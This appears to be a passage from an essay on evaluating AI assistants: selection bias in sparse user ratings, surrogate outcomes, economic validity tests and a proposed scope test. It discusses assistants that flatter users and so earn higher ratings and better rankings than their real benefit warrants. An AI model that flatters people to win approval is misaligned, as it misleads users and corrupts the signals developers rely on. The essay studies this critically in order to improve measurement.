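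In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a working system whose user ratings implied that 34% of its replies were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. They tested their correction on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method was off by 4 to 13 points when given rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and by 22 to 33 points without it. Even a perfect correction would only recover the ratings all users would have given, which would be a more representative measure of approval but still not a measure of benefit.

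Nonresponse can also reverse the ranking of models A and B. Suppose A helps 50 of every 100 users and B helps 57, and that 80% of the users they helped answer the follow-up but only 40% of the others do. Among those who answer, A appears to have helped 67% and B 73%. Both figures are too high, but B still ranks first. Now suppose that A flatters people more, so the users it didn't help are more embarrassed and only 20% of them answer. A's figure then rises to 80%, above B's 73%.

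Paying people to answer or contacting some of the silent users again may reduce the problem. The developer can also report how much the missing answers could matter. If 60 of A's 100 users answer and 40 say it helped, the true share among all 100 is between 40% and 80%. People who agree to take part may also differ from the rest in other ways. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of survey panels that combine people and AI, found that people who said they would probably join had a more positive attitude to AI (average score 3.63) than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.13).

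### Early signs of later benefit

A *surrogate outcome* is an early result that stands in for a later one. Doctors testing an AIDS drug, for example, can measure the virus in patients' blood long before they know who survives. Developers could similarly look for something measurable within a month that predicts how users are doing after a year.

Suppose past records show that 70% of new business owners who had written a full budget within one month were still solvent a year later, compared with 40% of those who hadn't. A new version of the assistant raises the share of owners with a budget from 20% to 50%. The predicted share who stay solvent then rises from 46% to 55%. Economists call such a prediction a *surrogate index*, which can combine many early measures.

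*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. The developer must assign the new version as if at random, and the past records must show the same relationship between early and late results as the new experiment. The new version must also affect the late result only through the early measures. If the assistant wrote the budgets itself for owners who never read them, it would produce many budgets but perhaps no additional solvent companies.

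Surrogates can work well for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a policy chosen to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short and long experiments rarely give opposite results. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

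The experts' exceptions include changes to content quality, which are probably the closest parallel to flattery. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they watched more than the comparison group.

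Sigerson and colleagues also give an example of a surrogate that stops working once a company tries to raise it. Suppose people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity rises that day without any of the reasons that made it a sign of later activity. Surrogates learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, can also mislead about another, such as ranking. The experts agreed that a company can't check a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

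A surrogate can perfectly predict a long-run outcome that doesn't measure benefit to users. In most of these examples, the outcome is activity or revenue. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that recommendation systems designed for "long-term value" mostly measure it by retention or sustained engagement. A developer who measured an assistant's value this way would better predict which users return, but still wouldn't know whether the assistant helped them.

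Anderson and colleagues suggest signals that are closer to benefit. The ones that take the fewest resources are features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to check these against real outcomes. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out takes more resources. Comparing whole conversations by their results, such as whether the user later regretted a decision, takes the most, but researchers don't have to decide which reply was responsible.

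### Validity tests from economics

Economists can't look up the true value of a clean lake, so they also check whether survey answers behave as true values would. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes testing language models this way when no answer key exists. The paper is about the models' own advice, and the last column below extends its questions to users' ratings.

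| Concept | Alexander and Kling's question about a model | A possible question about ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the question it claims to? | Do users know whether to rate tone, accuracy or usefulness? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore the rest? | Do ratings rise with benefit and ignore compliments? |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts and formats lead to the same conclusion? | Do thumbs, stars and side-by-side choices rank replies alike? |
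| Criterion validity | Do the model's answers match its actions? | Do ratings match outcomes in a random sample? |
| Reliability | Are results stable across repeated runs and versions? | Do users rate the same reply the same way twice? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? | Do users do best by rating honestly? |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently if it believes the stakes are real? | Do ratings change when users believe they matter? |

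Alexander and Kling used a published survey about water quality in American rivers to ask six models how a household should vote. They varied the improvement, the region, the household's income and the annual tax, and collected 16,200 votes. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended paying $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

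Other tests checked sensitivity to scope, since cleaning up a whole region should be worth at least as much as cleaning up only the household's own watershed within it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed every comparison the researchers could score, but their values averaged about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. Alexander and Kling conclude that a model can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because the tests measure only whether its answers are coherent. They used only one survey and didn't check whether listing "No" before "Yes" affected the votes.

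### A scope test for ratings

A scope test of ratings would check whether people give higher ratings to replies that help more. The developer could show separate groups of raters the same lunch plan with replies that each correct one mistake. The replies would be nearly identical, with the same length and tone, but the correction would save the owner $20 a year in one version, $2,000 in another and $20,000 in a third. Another set of replies would keep the savings at $2,000 and add a compliment.

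Suppose the average rating is 0.1 stars higher when the assistant saves a user $20,000 than when it saves them $20, and 0.4 stars higher when the assistant adds a compliment. Training on those ratings would reward one compliment four times as much as an extra $19,980 in savings. The developer could also use this result to decide where to correct the ratings, because it measures a bias that affects some replies more than others.

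Raters might ignore the savings because they don't notice them or because they don't care about the amount. To find out which, the developer could state the savings in some replies and leave raters to work them out in others. If ratings rise only when the savings are stated, expert or delayed ratings might help. If ratings don't rise even then, asking more carefully probably won't be enough.

Thumbs buttons are poorly suited to this test. If 90% of people already approve of a reply that saves them $20, approval can rise by at most 10 points for any larger amount. Star ratings have a ceiling too, but side-by-side comparisons avoid some of the problem. If one reply includes everything in the other plus a second useful correction, raters should rarely prefer the shorter one. This version of the test is easier to pass, though, because raters who see both replies can tell what the researcher is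 varying.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 stars takes about 1,570 raters per version if ratings have a standard deviation of one star. Ratings that passed the test could still be too high, or rise too slowly with the size of the benefit, so the developer would also need data on some real outcomes. Because training changes the replies, the developer would have to repeat the test with new replies after each round.
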